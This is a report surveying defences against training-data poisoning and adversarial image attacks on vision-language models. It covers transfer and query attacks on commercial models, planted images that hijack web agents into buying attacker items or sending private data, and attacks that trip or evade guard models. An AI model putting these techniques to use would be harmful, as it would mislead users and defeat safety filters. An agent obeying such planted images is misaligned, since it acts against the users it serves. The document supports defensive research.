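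This trade-off didn't protect against the third attack, a backdoor in an image-search model, triggered by an ordinary word. With two phrasings, TraceGuard found 13% of the poison instead of all of it. The attack was no weaker, and its success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. These results varied a lot between training runs, but they show that an attacker can sometimes evade the filter without weakening the attack.

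The share of poison matters too. When tested at different poison rates, TraceGuard found none of the BadCLIP++ samples at the four rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of each dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the main test, where it found all of them at a rate that works out to about 0.3%. The researchers drew new samples of the data for the later tests, so detection may depend on which clean pairs are present. It certainly depends on the encoder, since detection of BadCLIP++ fell from 100% to 1% with a slightly different version of CLIP.

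TraceGuard also always removes some data, even from a dataset that nobody has attacked. It discarded 5% to 10% of each clean dataset from a single source and 20% of a clean mixture of four sources. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions 3M but only 6% of those from one part of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A developer who combines many sources could lose most of the data from one of them without realising it.

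### SAGE and the value of two confirmed poisons

A developer who has already found some poisoned images can search for more like them. SAGE does this with only 22 expert-checked examples: two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons.

Training an ordinary classifier on 22 examples would fail, because it would memorise them. Han and colleagues instead train an image encoder on CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes. In each round, the encoder's features are used to predict the class of some pictures from their similarity to others, and training adjusts the encoder to improve these predictions. Similar pictures end up close together. The encoder then stays fixed, and SAGE gives each unchecked picture i a poison score:

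score_i = Σ_j g_j · exp(τ · s_ij) / Σ_j exp(τ · s_ij)

The sums run over the 22 checked examples. s_ij is the cosine similarity between the features of pictures i and j, g_j is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean example, and τ sets how strongly the nearest examples dominate. SAGE removes picture i if its score is at least 0.5. With 20 clean examples and two poisons, this requires each poison to carry, on average, at least ten times the weight of a clean example.

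On CIFAR-10, where 1% of the training images were poisoned, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images in total, including roughly 270 to 505 clean ones, which is at most about 1% of the clean data. The targeted attacks then succeeded in no more than 5% of trials. SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks. It reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, but another backdoor still worked 46% of the time.

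The results were also weaker on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training pictures. With 250 poisons (0.25%), SAGE found about half of them and also removed 61 clean pictures. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, or from six successes in 20 trials to two.

The filter probably doesn't cause all of the reported drop in accuracy. When the classifier was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from about 95% to 90% with SAGE. It fell by a similar amount with Deep k-NN, which removed only about 200 images. Removing so few is unlikely to explain a five-point drop, so the training set-up may be responsible.

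Finding the two confirmed poisons is the harder problem. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, an expert who recognises every poison has to check about 200 random pictures to find two. At a rate of 0.01%, it takes about 20,000. Recognition is also unreliable. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with perturbed features and correct labels. SAGE therefore seems most useful after an incident. A developer who discovers that someone bought a listed domain and swapped its pictures already has confirmed examples to start from.

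The choice of clean examples matters more than their number. SAGE removed about 200 clean pictures when the researchers took two examples from each of the ten classes, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they picked the examples at random. Web images with free-form captions aren't sorted into classes, so a developer would have to decide what counts as a balanced selection. Han and colleagues suggest ways to evade SAGE, such as making the poisoned images less alike, but they haven't tested any.

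### LightShed and the artists' tools

Anyone can download Nightshade and Glaze, so a developer can make as many confirmed examples of altered images as they like. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) explains that LightShed relies on this. Its builders run clean pictures through the tools and train a network on the pairs of clean and altered versions.

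The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. Here the output is an estimate of the perturbation alone. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe what happens next. LightShed calculates the entropy of the estimate, which measures how varied its values are. A blank estimate has an entropy of zero. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the estimate:

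x_clean = x − δ_estimated

*LightShed*, by Foerster, Behrouzi and Rieger, reports that its method detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. It also reports that one model can recognise the perturbations of several tools. Martin and colleagues suggest that detection works because Glaze and Nightshade perturbations have a regular structure that follows each image's content and recurs across images. Applying both tools in sequence made this structure easier to detect.

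A developer who only wants to avoid the poison can detect poisoned pictures and discard them, which still keeps the artist's work out of the training set. If the developer removes the perturbation instead, the artist loses that protection, because the developer can train on the restored picture. The University of Cambridge quotes Foerster, a doctoral student there, as warning that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used without consent.

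The Glaze team has responded to earlier removal methods by updating its tool and by criticizing the methods. *GLEAN* (2024) reports that the team released version 2.1, which it said was more resistant to methods that add noise or discard detail, and pointed out that these methods reduce picture quality. The team's *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) challenges a method that searches for a similar picture that a generator can reproduce easily. According to Martin and colleagues, the dispute is about whether this method still works against well-chosen Glaze settings and under realistic scraping conditions. The objection about quality applies less to LightShed, which tries to subtract only the perturbation instead of redrawing the picture.

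A new version of a tool could defeat a detector trained on the old one until the developer makes new training pairs. If an attacker writes a private tool, the developer can't use it to make those pairs. LightShed's near-perfect score therefore applies to known public tools, and is little evidence of how well it would detect a deliberate attack that uses a new method.

### Limiting what suspect pairs can teach

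Some defences leave suspicious image-caption pairs in the dataset and change the training instead. RoCLIP re-pairs images and captions while CLIP trains, so an image isn't always matched with its original caption. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of ToxicTextCLIP, an attack TraceGuard had failed to stop, by 93 percentage points. However, it also lowered performance on clean data by 18 points and had no effect on the targeted attack on a single image.

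RobustIT, which protects the fine-tuning of VLMs, had similar trade-offs. It reduced the success rate of the MP-Nav attack by 94 points but lowered clean-task performance by 37 points. It stopped another backdoor attack, but clean-task performance fell by 92 points, which leaves the model useless. These figures come from a paper proposing a competing method, although the tests used RobustIT's published settings.

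EPIC drops examples during training if their effect on the model's weights is unlike that of other examples. Han and colleagues found that it kept the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at or below 15%. When the model was trained from scratch, EPIC discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 images, but only about 60 of the 500 poisoned images were among them.

For image generators, a developer can harden the encoder that Nightshade is designed to fool. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this with adversarial training in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*. In each step, they compute a perturbation of up to 8/255 that makes the encoder's features as misleading as possible, then adjust the encoder so that the picture can still be rebuilt correctly from those features. A second loss term keeps the features of clean pictures close to their old values, so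 the rest of the generator still works. Training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures, and the researchers report better resistance to Nightshade with no loss of image quality on most measures. An attacker who can download the hardened encoder could prepare new perturbations against it.

Someone teaching an image generator a new object from a handful of pictures can also limit the effect of poison during training. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that learns only a new word for the object and leaves the generator unchanged. During training, the software adds varying amounts of random noise to each picture, and the generator predicts the noise. The researchers found that poison does most of its damage at low and middle noise levels. Their defence compresses the pictures as JPEGs, trains only at high noise levels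 and ignores everything outside the object. Across six kinds of poison, the results were close to those from clean pictures. The defence suits small personal collections, because someone has to mark where the object is.

### What these rates mean for a web-scale dataset

Of these filters, only the CLIP similarity threshold has a publicly documented use at web scale, in the creation of LAION-5B, and nobody knows how much poison it removed there. Li and colleagues timed parts of TraceGuard on up to about 600,000 examples, about 0.15% of the size of LAION-400M. The largest test of SAGE used 100,000 images.

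Poison is likely to be much rarer on the web than in these tests. The lowest poisoning rate tested with SAGE was 0.25%, which is 25 times the 0.01% that Carlini and colleagues considered for purchased domains. Computing time may be a smaller obstacle. SAGE takes four minutes to process 50,000 small images, so 400 million would take about 22 days on one graphics card, and longer if the images were larger.

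Suppose an attacker has placed 40,000 poisons among 400 million pairs, and a filter catches 95% of the poison but wrongly flags 1% of clean pairs. The share of flagged pairs that are really poison is

38,000 / (38,000 + 3,999,600) ≈ 0.9%

The filter removes 38,000 poisons and about 4 million clean pairs. A developer can usually tolerate losing 1% of a dataset, so automatic removal makes sense. Manual review is impractical because a reviewer would have to look at more than 100 flagged pairs to find one poison. At TraceGuard's average rates, the filter would remove about 39,400 poisons but also 21.6 million clean pairs.

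A filter that raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean pictures could still have a false alarm rate as high as 0.3%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 1.2 million image-text pairs in a dataset of 400 million.

A second filter can narrow the search. If it has the same rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, 36,100 poisoned pairs and about 40,000 clean ones fail both filters, so nearly half of the pairs left to check are poisoned. Real filters are unlikely to be that independent, since both may flag the same unusual but harmless picture.

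The first filter also leaves 2,000 of the 40,000 poisoned images in the dataset. If the attacker spread the 40,000 evenly over 1,000 targets and the filter misses them at random, about two remain for each target, which is probably too few to matter. If all 2,000 share a target, the attack could still work. Carlini and colleagues used half as many per attack on a dataset of this size, and six of their ten attacks succeeded. The misses may not be random. A filter with a 95% detection rate could catch 38,000 crudely mislabelled pictures and miss every sample of a 2,000-picture clean-label backdoor.

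## Sending adversarial images directly to a deployed model

Anyone with an account can upload a picture to a public VLM and read the answer. An attacker who does this chooses the picture, the accompanying message and when to send them, and doesn't have to wait for a crawler or get past a training filter. They don't have the model's weights, but they can prepare the picture on surrogate models, learn from the target's answers, or do both.

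### Why a picture made for one model misleads another

Suppose the attacker wants a closed model to describe a photograph of a cat as a marble statue. A perturbation made on one open encoder relies partly on that encoder's quirks, which the closed model may not share, and partly on patterns that many encoders respond to, such as the look of carved stone.

Let g_m be the direction in which feature matching on encoder m changes the picture in one round. In simplified form, it is

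g_m = s + q_m

where s is the part that works on most encoders and q_m is the part that works only on this one. An attacker with M encoders can average their directions:

(1/M) Σ_m g_m = s + (1/M) Σ_m q_m

Averaging leaves the shared part at full strength. If the quirks are unrelated and about equally strong, their average with M encoders is 1/√M as strong as a single one, which is 58% with three encoders and 45% with five. In practice, encoders with similar training have some quirks in common, and those don't cancel out.

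In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested their attack with one surrogate model and with three. With a single CLIP encoder, the attack succeeded 6% of the time on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. With three CLIP encoders of different sizes, the rates were 43%, 82% and 55% on 100 image pairs.

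Adding encoders trained differently from CLIP should help further, because they are less likely to share its quirks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. Their attack, MPCAttack, combines CLIP with the encoder of InternVL, an open VLM, and with DINOv2, which learned from images without text. Later attacks have adopted the same combination.

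However, the extra encoders seem to add little on their own. M-Attack, a 2025 attack, reached 23.4% on GPT-5.4 when Yuan and colleagues ran it with three CLIP encoders, and 21.9% when Jia and colleagues ran it with those three plus InternVL and DINOv2. A related attack, FOA-Attack, reached 27.3% with the three encoders and 29.6% with the larger set. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different target pictures and prompts, but a large benefit from the additional encoders would probably have shown up.

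Recent attacks have gained more from changing which features they match. Older ones compare a single list of features for the whole picture. An encoder also produces a list for each small patch, and IAU-FOA, the attack by Jia and colleagues, uses these too. It sorts each picture's patches into groups, pairs similar groups and gives less weight to groups without a close match. It also varies the picture's brightness and colour balance during the calculation, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one rendering. With the same five encoders, IAU-FOA succeeded 67.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 29.6% for its predecessor, FOA-Attack.

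*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 60.8% on the same model with another method. The attack starts with a coarse version of the target picture, adds detail in stages, and also matches features from the encoders' intermediate layers. Without the intermediate-layer features, the success rate in a smaller test fell from 69% to 36%.

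These attacks take little computing. Wang and colleagues needed an average of 109 seconds per picture. If a suitable graphics card rents for $2 an hour, that is about 6 cents. The perturbation budget limits attackers more. When Yuan and colleagues tested three closed models, the average success rate was 60% at the usual budget of 16/255, 28% at 8/255 and 4% at 4/255. Raising the budget to 32/255 increased the rate to 80%, but people are much more likely to notice such a large change.

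### Tests on newer models

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA and two older attacks on five recent commercial models. They used 1,000 pairs of photographs and altered one in each pair so that the model would describe it as if it were the other.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
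| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

With 1,000 pairs, each rate is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so the gap between Sol and Terra could be due to chance. The gap between OpenAI's models and Google's is too large for that.

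The 66.7% average is more informative than some higher figures in the same study. Jia and colleagues chose the attack's settings by testing them on six earlier commercial models with 100 pairs of pictures. The finished attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on those pairs, but its average on the same six models was 75.0% with 1,000 pairs. The five models in the August test were not used to choose the settings, so their results better indicate how the attack would perform on a model the attacker has not tried before.

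Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. MPCAttack succeeded 88.0% of the time on GPT-5 in tests by Li and colleagues, but 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and 31.5% on GPT-5.6 Sol in tests by Jia and colleagues. On Anthropic's models, its success rate rose from 8.2% on Claude 3.5 to 72.4% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 68.3% on Claude Opus 5. The companies don't publish details of their encoders, so outsiders can only guess at the reasons. OpenAI's improvement gave limited protection against IAU-FOA, a newer method that succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol about twice as often as MPCAttack.

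Letting the model reason before it answers makes little difference to the attack's success rate. Yuan and colleagues tested three models with and without extended reasoning, and the rates differed by less than three percentage points. They suggest that the attack corrupts the visual information before the reasoning starts.

### What counts as a success

It is easy to tell whether an attack on a classifier has worked, because the output is a category. A VLM outputs sentences, so researchers have to decide how close a description must be to the one the attacker wanted to count as a success.

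Jia and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues use almost the same procedure. The model under attack describes the altered cat photograph and, separately, the real photograph of the statue. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then compares the two descriptions, without the pictures, and gives them a similarity score from 0 to 1. Its instructions, as Yuan and colleagues print them, include this scale:

- 0.3–0.5: related but not highly similar
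- 0.5–0.7: the same subject, with a different perspective or missing details
- 0.7–0.8: the same subject, with the core meaning aligned
- 0.8–0.9: the same subject, with highly related descriptions
- 1.0: nearly identical in meaning

Jia and colleagues count a score of at least 0.5 as a success. Yuan and colleagues also use 0.5 for their main results, but they report three other thresholds as well:

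| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |

Most of the difference between the 66.7% and 3.3% success rates comes from the threshold, so the lower rate doesn't show that GPT-5.2 resists such attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate on GPT-5.2 is 46.9%. The rest of the difference could come from the models, attacks and surrogates, which differed between the two studies, or from the length of the descriptions. Jia and colleagues asked for at most 25 words, while Yuan and colleagues set no limit. Longer descriptions contain more details that can disagree, which makes a score of 0.9 harder to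 reach.

The right threshold depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker only needs the model to report a statue of any kind, 0.5 is reasonable. The threshold should be higher if the model has to report a particular scene in detail, though 0.9 may be too strict even then, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph could easily differ enough to fall below it.

A threshold of 0.3 is too lenient. Four weak attacks in the same study almost never reached 0.5 on the six models in the table, but they passed 0.3 up to 9% of the time. Some of those passes are probably chance resemblances between unrelated pictures. A threshold of 0.5 can also be too lenient. On Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the same four attacks passed 0.5 between 9% and 16% of the time, so a "success" there may have little to do with the perturbation.

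To check the scores, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o choose up to three nouns from the description of the target picture, then looked for those nouns or their synonyms in the description of the altered one. Most of the nouns appeared in 52% of cases for GPT-5.4, 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 64% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are roughly in line with the results at the 0.5 threshold, although Gemini's is 13 points higher. All the nouns appeared in only 20% to 28% of cases. The check relies partly on GPT-4o, but it suggests that the models often name the attacker's subject and less often describe the whole scene.

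Studies that use the same threshold still aren't fully comparable. Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested MPCAttack on GPT-5.4 and got nearly the same result, 39.0% and 38.3%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, they measured 69.7% and 76.5%, but the paper that introduced MPCAttack had reported only 32.5%. That paper describes using a smaller judge, such as GPT-4o-mini, which may explain part of the gap. Comparisons between attacks are therefore most reliable within a single study.

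A low success rate may not matter much to an attacker who can start from any picture. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, which is 1.5 at 66.7%, about 8 at 12.1% and about 30 at 3.3%. At 109 seconds per picture, preparing 30 takes less than an hour. An attacker who has to get one specific photograph past a model has fewer options, because if one perturbation of it fails, the next may fail too.

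### Improving a picture with the target's own answers

A query attack doesn't need a surrogate. If the service returns a confidence score with each label, the attacker can make a small change to the picture and check whether the score for "cat" falls, say from 0.91 to 0.89. The attacker keeps changes that lower the score and undoes the others. Testing every colour value of a 224-by-224-pixel picture separately would take 150,528 queries, so practical attacks change whole blocks of the picture at once.

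Many services return only the final label. Most small changes then have no visible effect, because the answer stays "cat" until the picture crosses the boundary to another category. A label-only, or hard-label, attack measures how far away that boundary is. For a picture x with label y and a pattern of changes v, the distance is

d(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which F(x + r·v) ≠ y

where F is the label that the service returns. The attacker finds r by repeated halving. If the picture is misread at full strength, they try half strength, then a quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer. Ten queries narrow the distance to about a thousandth of the original range. The attacker then alters the pattern, checks whether the boundary has come closer, and stops once d(v) is within the perturbation budget.

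*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, a version that needs fewer queries. It starts from a pattern of coarser and finer detail that image classifiers tend to be sensitive to, whereas older attacks start from random noise or the same change to every pixel. DPAttack then flips whole patches of its pattern from lighter to darker or the reverse.

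The table shows how often five label-only attacks fooled ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, within a given number of queries. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 steps out of 255, and any wrong label counted as a success.

| Attack | 50 queries | 200 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 6.0% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 23.0% |
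| TtBA | 0% | 10.5% | 32.5% | 59.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 51.0% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71.0% | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 75.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

A few difficult pictures account for many of the queries. With a limit of 3,000 queries, DPAttack needed 39 for the median picture but 180 on average. Against a large CLIP model, which was harder to fool, it succeeded on 39.5% of pictures within 50 queries and 78.5% within 1,000, and reached 100% only when the limit was 40,000.

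### Results on commercial labelling services

Liu and colleagues also tried DPAttack on four services that label pictures for paying customers. They used photographs from ImageNet and compared the results with ADBA, the strongest of the older attacks in their earlier tests. These are the results at a budget of 0.05:

| Service | ADBA: success | ADBA: average queries | DPAttack: success | DPAttack: average queries |
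|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Tencent | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Baidu | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |

At twice the budget, DPAttack succeeded at least 97% of the time on every service, with about 16 queries.

Surprisingly, Google's service was much easier to fool than ResNet-50, on which 50 queries were enough for only 55% of pictures. This may be because commercial services choose from many overlapping labels. If the top label for the cat photograph changes from "cat" to "whiskers", a test that accepts any different label may count the attack as a success, even though the service has hardly misread the picture. The attacks were also untargeted, so the attacker didn't choose which wrong label the service would give. Liu and colleagues describe targeted attacks as harder and leave them to future work.

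These services return labels, so the figures don't carry over directly to a VLM that answers in sentences. To run such an attack on a VLM, the attacker would have to ask a question with a fixed set of answers or score each description for similarity to the one they want.

### What queries cost and who might notice

Wu and colleagues listed prices for commercial captioning that work out to roughly $0.70 to $1.30 per 1,000 queries. If labelling costs about the same, 20 queries would cost less than three cents, and even the 40,000 allowed for the most difficult pictures on CLIP would cost around $30 to $50. Price therefore does little to deter someone who wants to alter a few valuable pictures, though it adds up for someone who needs thousands.

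Being noticed is a greater risk. Thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account are conspicuous, especially if the service uses stateful detection, which compares each query with earlier ones. Twenty could look like a customer retrying a failed upload. The early pictures in an attack can also reveal it. RayS's starting pattern had to change colour values by about half their full range, on average, before ResNet-50 misclassified the picture, which visibly damages it. DPAttack's starting pattern had to change them by about 20 steps out of 255.

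The attacker's risk also depends on how the service responds to a failed attempt. A labelling service returns the correct label, but on a platform that moderates uploads, every failed query submits the forbidden picture again, and the operator may suspend the account. A transfer attack avoids most of this risk because the attacker prepares the image offline and may need to upload only once.

An attacker can also combine the methods by preparing images on surrogate models and keeping only those that work on the target, as Wu and colleagues did with commercial captioners. The attacker can then reuse those images, although an update to the target model may stop some of them from working.

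### How far one upload reaches

An adversarial image uploaded to a chatbot usually produces one wrong answer, which only the attacker reads. A wrong answer matters to other people when a system uses it to control access, for example to approve images for a public site or verify someone's identity before opening an account. The effect can then last until somebody removes the image or closes the account.

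Evading moderation is probably easier than passing an identity check, because the attacker only has to make the model miss the forbidden content, and any harmless description will do. In tests by Li and colleagues, MPCAttack got GPT-4o to describe the chosen target 78.4% of the time and substantially changed its description 98.7% of the time. On Claude 3.5, the figures were 8.2% and 66.7%. The 66.7% may be inflated, since two attacks that almost never produced the chosen target were still counted as substantially changing the description 36% and 42% of the time.

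The transfer tests offer little evidence on whether an attack can make a system recognise one particular person, as an impostor would need, because the target pictures were everyday scenes and the models only had to describe them. A real check might compare two faces, read a document or ask whether a picture breaks a specific rule. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether their attack works when the model has to answer questions about a picture, and they did not design it for images full of text. They still advise against using a VLM as the only verification step in safety-critical decisions, which seems sensible because even a success rate of a few per cent is too high if an attacker can keep trying.

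There is little evidence of misuse outside research. Liu and colleagues warn that malicious users could turn their code against content filters, but the attacks on commercial services that they report are their own tests. The transfer studies likewise measure only what researchers could do. Real attacks could be hard to spot, because a successful one looks like an ordinary upload with an ordinary answer. Many attackers may also not need perturbations, since cropping, blurring or partly covering a banned picture takes no special knowledge and may get it past a filter.

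## Placing adversarial images where a deployed model will find them

An attacker can mislead a model without sending it anything directly. They can leave an image on a web page, in a photo library or beside a road, and wait for a system to process it while serving someone else. The victim is then usually that user, and one image can affect many users.

An attacker who leaves an image for a deployed model to find gives up some control. Other people decide which question accompanies the image, what appears next to it and when the model receives it. Software may shrink or compress the file before it reaches the model. The attacker can only guess at these conditions, so the perturbation has to work under many of them.

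### Web pages and screens read by AI agents

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks in a browser, such as buying a carpet or booking a tutor. In many agents, software takes a screenshot of the page and makes a labeled list of the items the agent could click. A VLM receives the screenshot, the list and the user's request, and writes an answer such as "click item 21 because it matches the product". The software extracts the command, and the browser carries it out.

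Anyone whose pictures appear on the page can try to influence that answer. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical attacker as a merchant or advertiser on a trustworthy website who controls one product picture or advertisement but can't change the site's code, its buttons or the agent's instructions.

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested WebMirage, an attack by someone in a similar position. It alters one picture on the page, such as a product thumbnail or a profile photo, to make the agent click the attacker's item instead of the one it would have chosen. The perturbation budget is 16/255.

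The researchers tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a practice shop, using four agent set-ups and six open VLMs. An attack counted as successful only if the browser actually clicked the attacker's item. They included only tasks that the agent had completed by choosing a different item when there was no attack, so every success means the attack changed the agent's decision.

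| Agent set-up | Strongest earlier attack | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena, items listed as text | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena, items numbered on the screenshot | 16.6% | 95.8% |
| Average | 17.4% | 91.9% |

The earlier attack did poorly partly because it always pushed the model towards the same answer, such as "click item 3". The item labelled 3 may be labelled 7 the next time the page loads, and the model would then click on somebody else's product.

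When SeeAct continued to the end of the task after a wrong click, it bought or booked the attacker's item in 86.9% of runs. In most of the other runs, page-loading errors, pop-ups or login requests prevented the purchase or booking. Few failed because the agent changed course.

When the altered picture was visible but irrelevant to the request, agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. An attacker can therefore divert people shopping for carpets with little effect on other users of the site, which makes complaints less likely.

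Agents that control a whole computer can do more harm than making a bad purchase. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) study malicious image patches, perturbed regions of the screen that make such an agent carry out a series of actions chosen by the attacker, such as sending them private data. The patch could sit in a social media post, an advertisement, a PDF file or a desktop wallpaper. They point out that if the actions include sharing the post, the image could spread from user to user like a computer worm.

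### New layouts, different sizes and other models

In both attacks, the attacker needs the weights of the agent's VLM to prepare the image. The image does not change after that, and the attacker needs no access to the running agent.

The figures in the table above come from page layouts that Han, Li and colleagues had used to prepare the images. They then tested the same images on pages where the picture had moved or had different neighbours. These are the averages for SeeAct across five VLMs:

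| Type of website | Layouts used in preparation | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 94% | 91% |
| Accommodation | 94% | 91% |
| Tutoring | 91% | 88% |
| Home services | 74% | 68% |

The attack still worked when the layout changed. In a stricter test with four suitable products on the page, Han, Li and colleagues changed the position and the neighbours, and success fell to 80% with the largest number of position changes. Rewording the user's request lowered success by only a few percentage points. Home services were harder to attack, perhaps because their pages use smaller thumbnails, which leave less room for the perturbation. Users of these services also tend to ask for attributes such as experience, which a picture doesn't show.

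Aichberger and colleagues likewise report that their patches work with user requests and screen layouts that they had not used in preparation.

An agent usually shrinks a screenshot before passing it to the VLM, which could remove much of the adversarial perturbation. Both teams therefore simulated the agent's resizing when computing their perturbations. Their images survive that resizing, but the attacker has to know how the agent processes screenshots as well as which model it uses.

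A website may also process a picture when the merchant uploads it. To avoid exposing real customers, Han, Li and colleagues swapped the pictures inside their own browser, so their main tests did not include this step. When they compressed every product picture as a moderate-quality JPEG, the attack's success rate fell from 91.9% to 75.2%, which suggests that ordinary compression by a website would weaken the attack but not stop it.

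Changing the model affects the attack's success most. Images prepared on one VLM still worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, such as a newer version of the same model, but only 4.5% to 24% of the time on models from other families. An agent's operator can't count on a routine upgrade to stop the attack, but switching to an unrelated model probably would in most cases.

This also limits what the results show about commercial agents. The six VLMs are open models from earlier generations, and the largest has 34 billion parameters. Transfer attacks have made closed models misdescribe photographs, which might be enough to sway a shopping agent, but making an agent click a particular item is harder. Dai and colleagues defend the focus on open models by arguing that many people will run agents on them to avoid paying for commercial ones.

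### Pictures that innocent users pass on

Many services check each request with a guard model, a separate VLM that classifies whether the picture and text break the rules. Attackers usually want the guard to miss something forbidden. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite attack, in which a harmless picture makes the guard reject a legitimate request.

An attacker alters a photograph of a street or a pet and publishes it on an image-sharing site. Someone downloads it and asks an online editor to brighten it. The editor's guard model flags the photograph as violent or sexual, so the editor rejects the request. The user sees nothing wrong with the picture, so the editor appears broken.

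The attacker's main difficulty is not knowing what the user will ask. To get around this, the attacker can move the picture's features towards those of many unsafe pictures at once. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with one unsafe picture as the target and 85% of the time with 100. A single target has its own colours and textures, which have little to do with why a guard would block it. The features that many unsafe pictures share are closer to what the guard responds to.

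They tested four open guards, using photographs that the guards had almost never flagged before. At a budget of 16/255, the false rejection rates on one of their two photo collections were:

| Guard model | Requests used in preparation | New requests that a user might make |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 98.9% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 98.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 97.1% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 95.3% | 75.6% |

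The last column is the realistic case, since the attacker in this scenario never writes the request. About 80% of the time, the attacker could also choose whether Llama Guard reported a violent crime or a sex-related one. That could be worse than a refused request if the service suspends accounts for such violations.

An image loses quality as people save and repost it, but the attack survived a single round of JPEG compression fairly well. At half the usual budget, its success rate fell from 78% to 71%. Shi and colleagues' own measurements give reason to doubt their claim that the changes are imperceptible. The altered pictures scored 0.31 on LPIPS at the full budget and 0.21 at half of it. LPIPS is the measure of visible difference that Nightshade also uses, and an identical copy scores 0.

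Images made for one guard worked on another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The researchers think this could help a company disrupt a competitor without affecting its own filter. It is also the attack's main weakness, because the attacker needs the weights of the exact guard, and each victim has to find the picture and submit it to a service that uses that guard. People might often do this with a popular meme or a widely used stock photograph, but there are no figures on how many people a picture would reach this way.

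Carlini and colleagues caused false rejections by poisoning training data, and these would affect every user who submitted the chosen picture. The attack by Shi and colleagues does not change the guard, so each altered copy causes harm only where somebody uploads it.

### Image-search collections

A text-to-image search system stores the features of every picture in its collection. When a user types a query, the system calculates the features of the text and ranks the pictures by their similarity to it. An attacker who can add one picture to the collection may be able to get it to the top of the results.

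Lazzaro, Mura and colleagues, in *Poison once, fool many*, start from a picture that may have nothing to do with the query. For a set Q of different wordings of the same request, their attack, Collisio, looks for the perturbation that maximises

Σ_q cos( f_text(q), f_image(x + δ) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the wordings q in Q. One of them might be "film about rising global temperatures" and another "climate change documentary". Users rarely type exactly what the attacker expected, and a picture that is close to all these wordings is likely to be close to others with the same meaning.

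The table shows how often the poisoned picture ranked first or in the top five at a small budget of 4/255. Flickr30k, like COCO (listed here as MSCOCO), consists of everyday photographs. The last two columns give the best result in each case.

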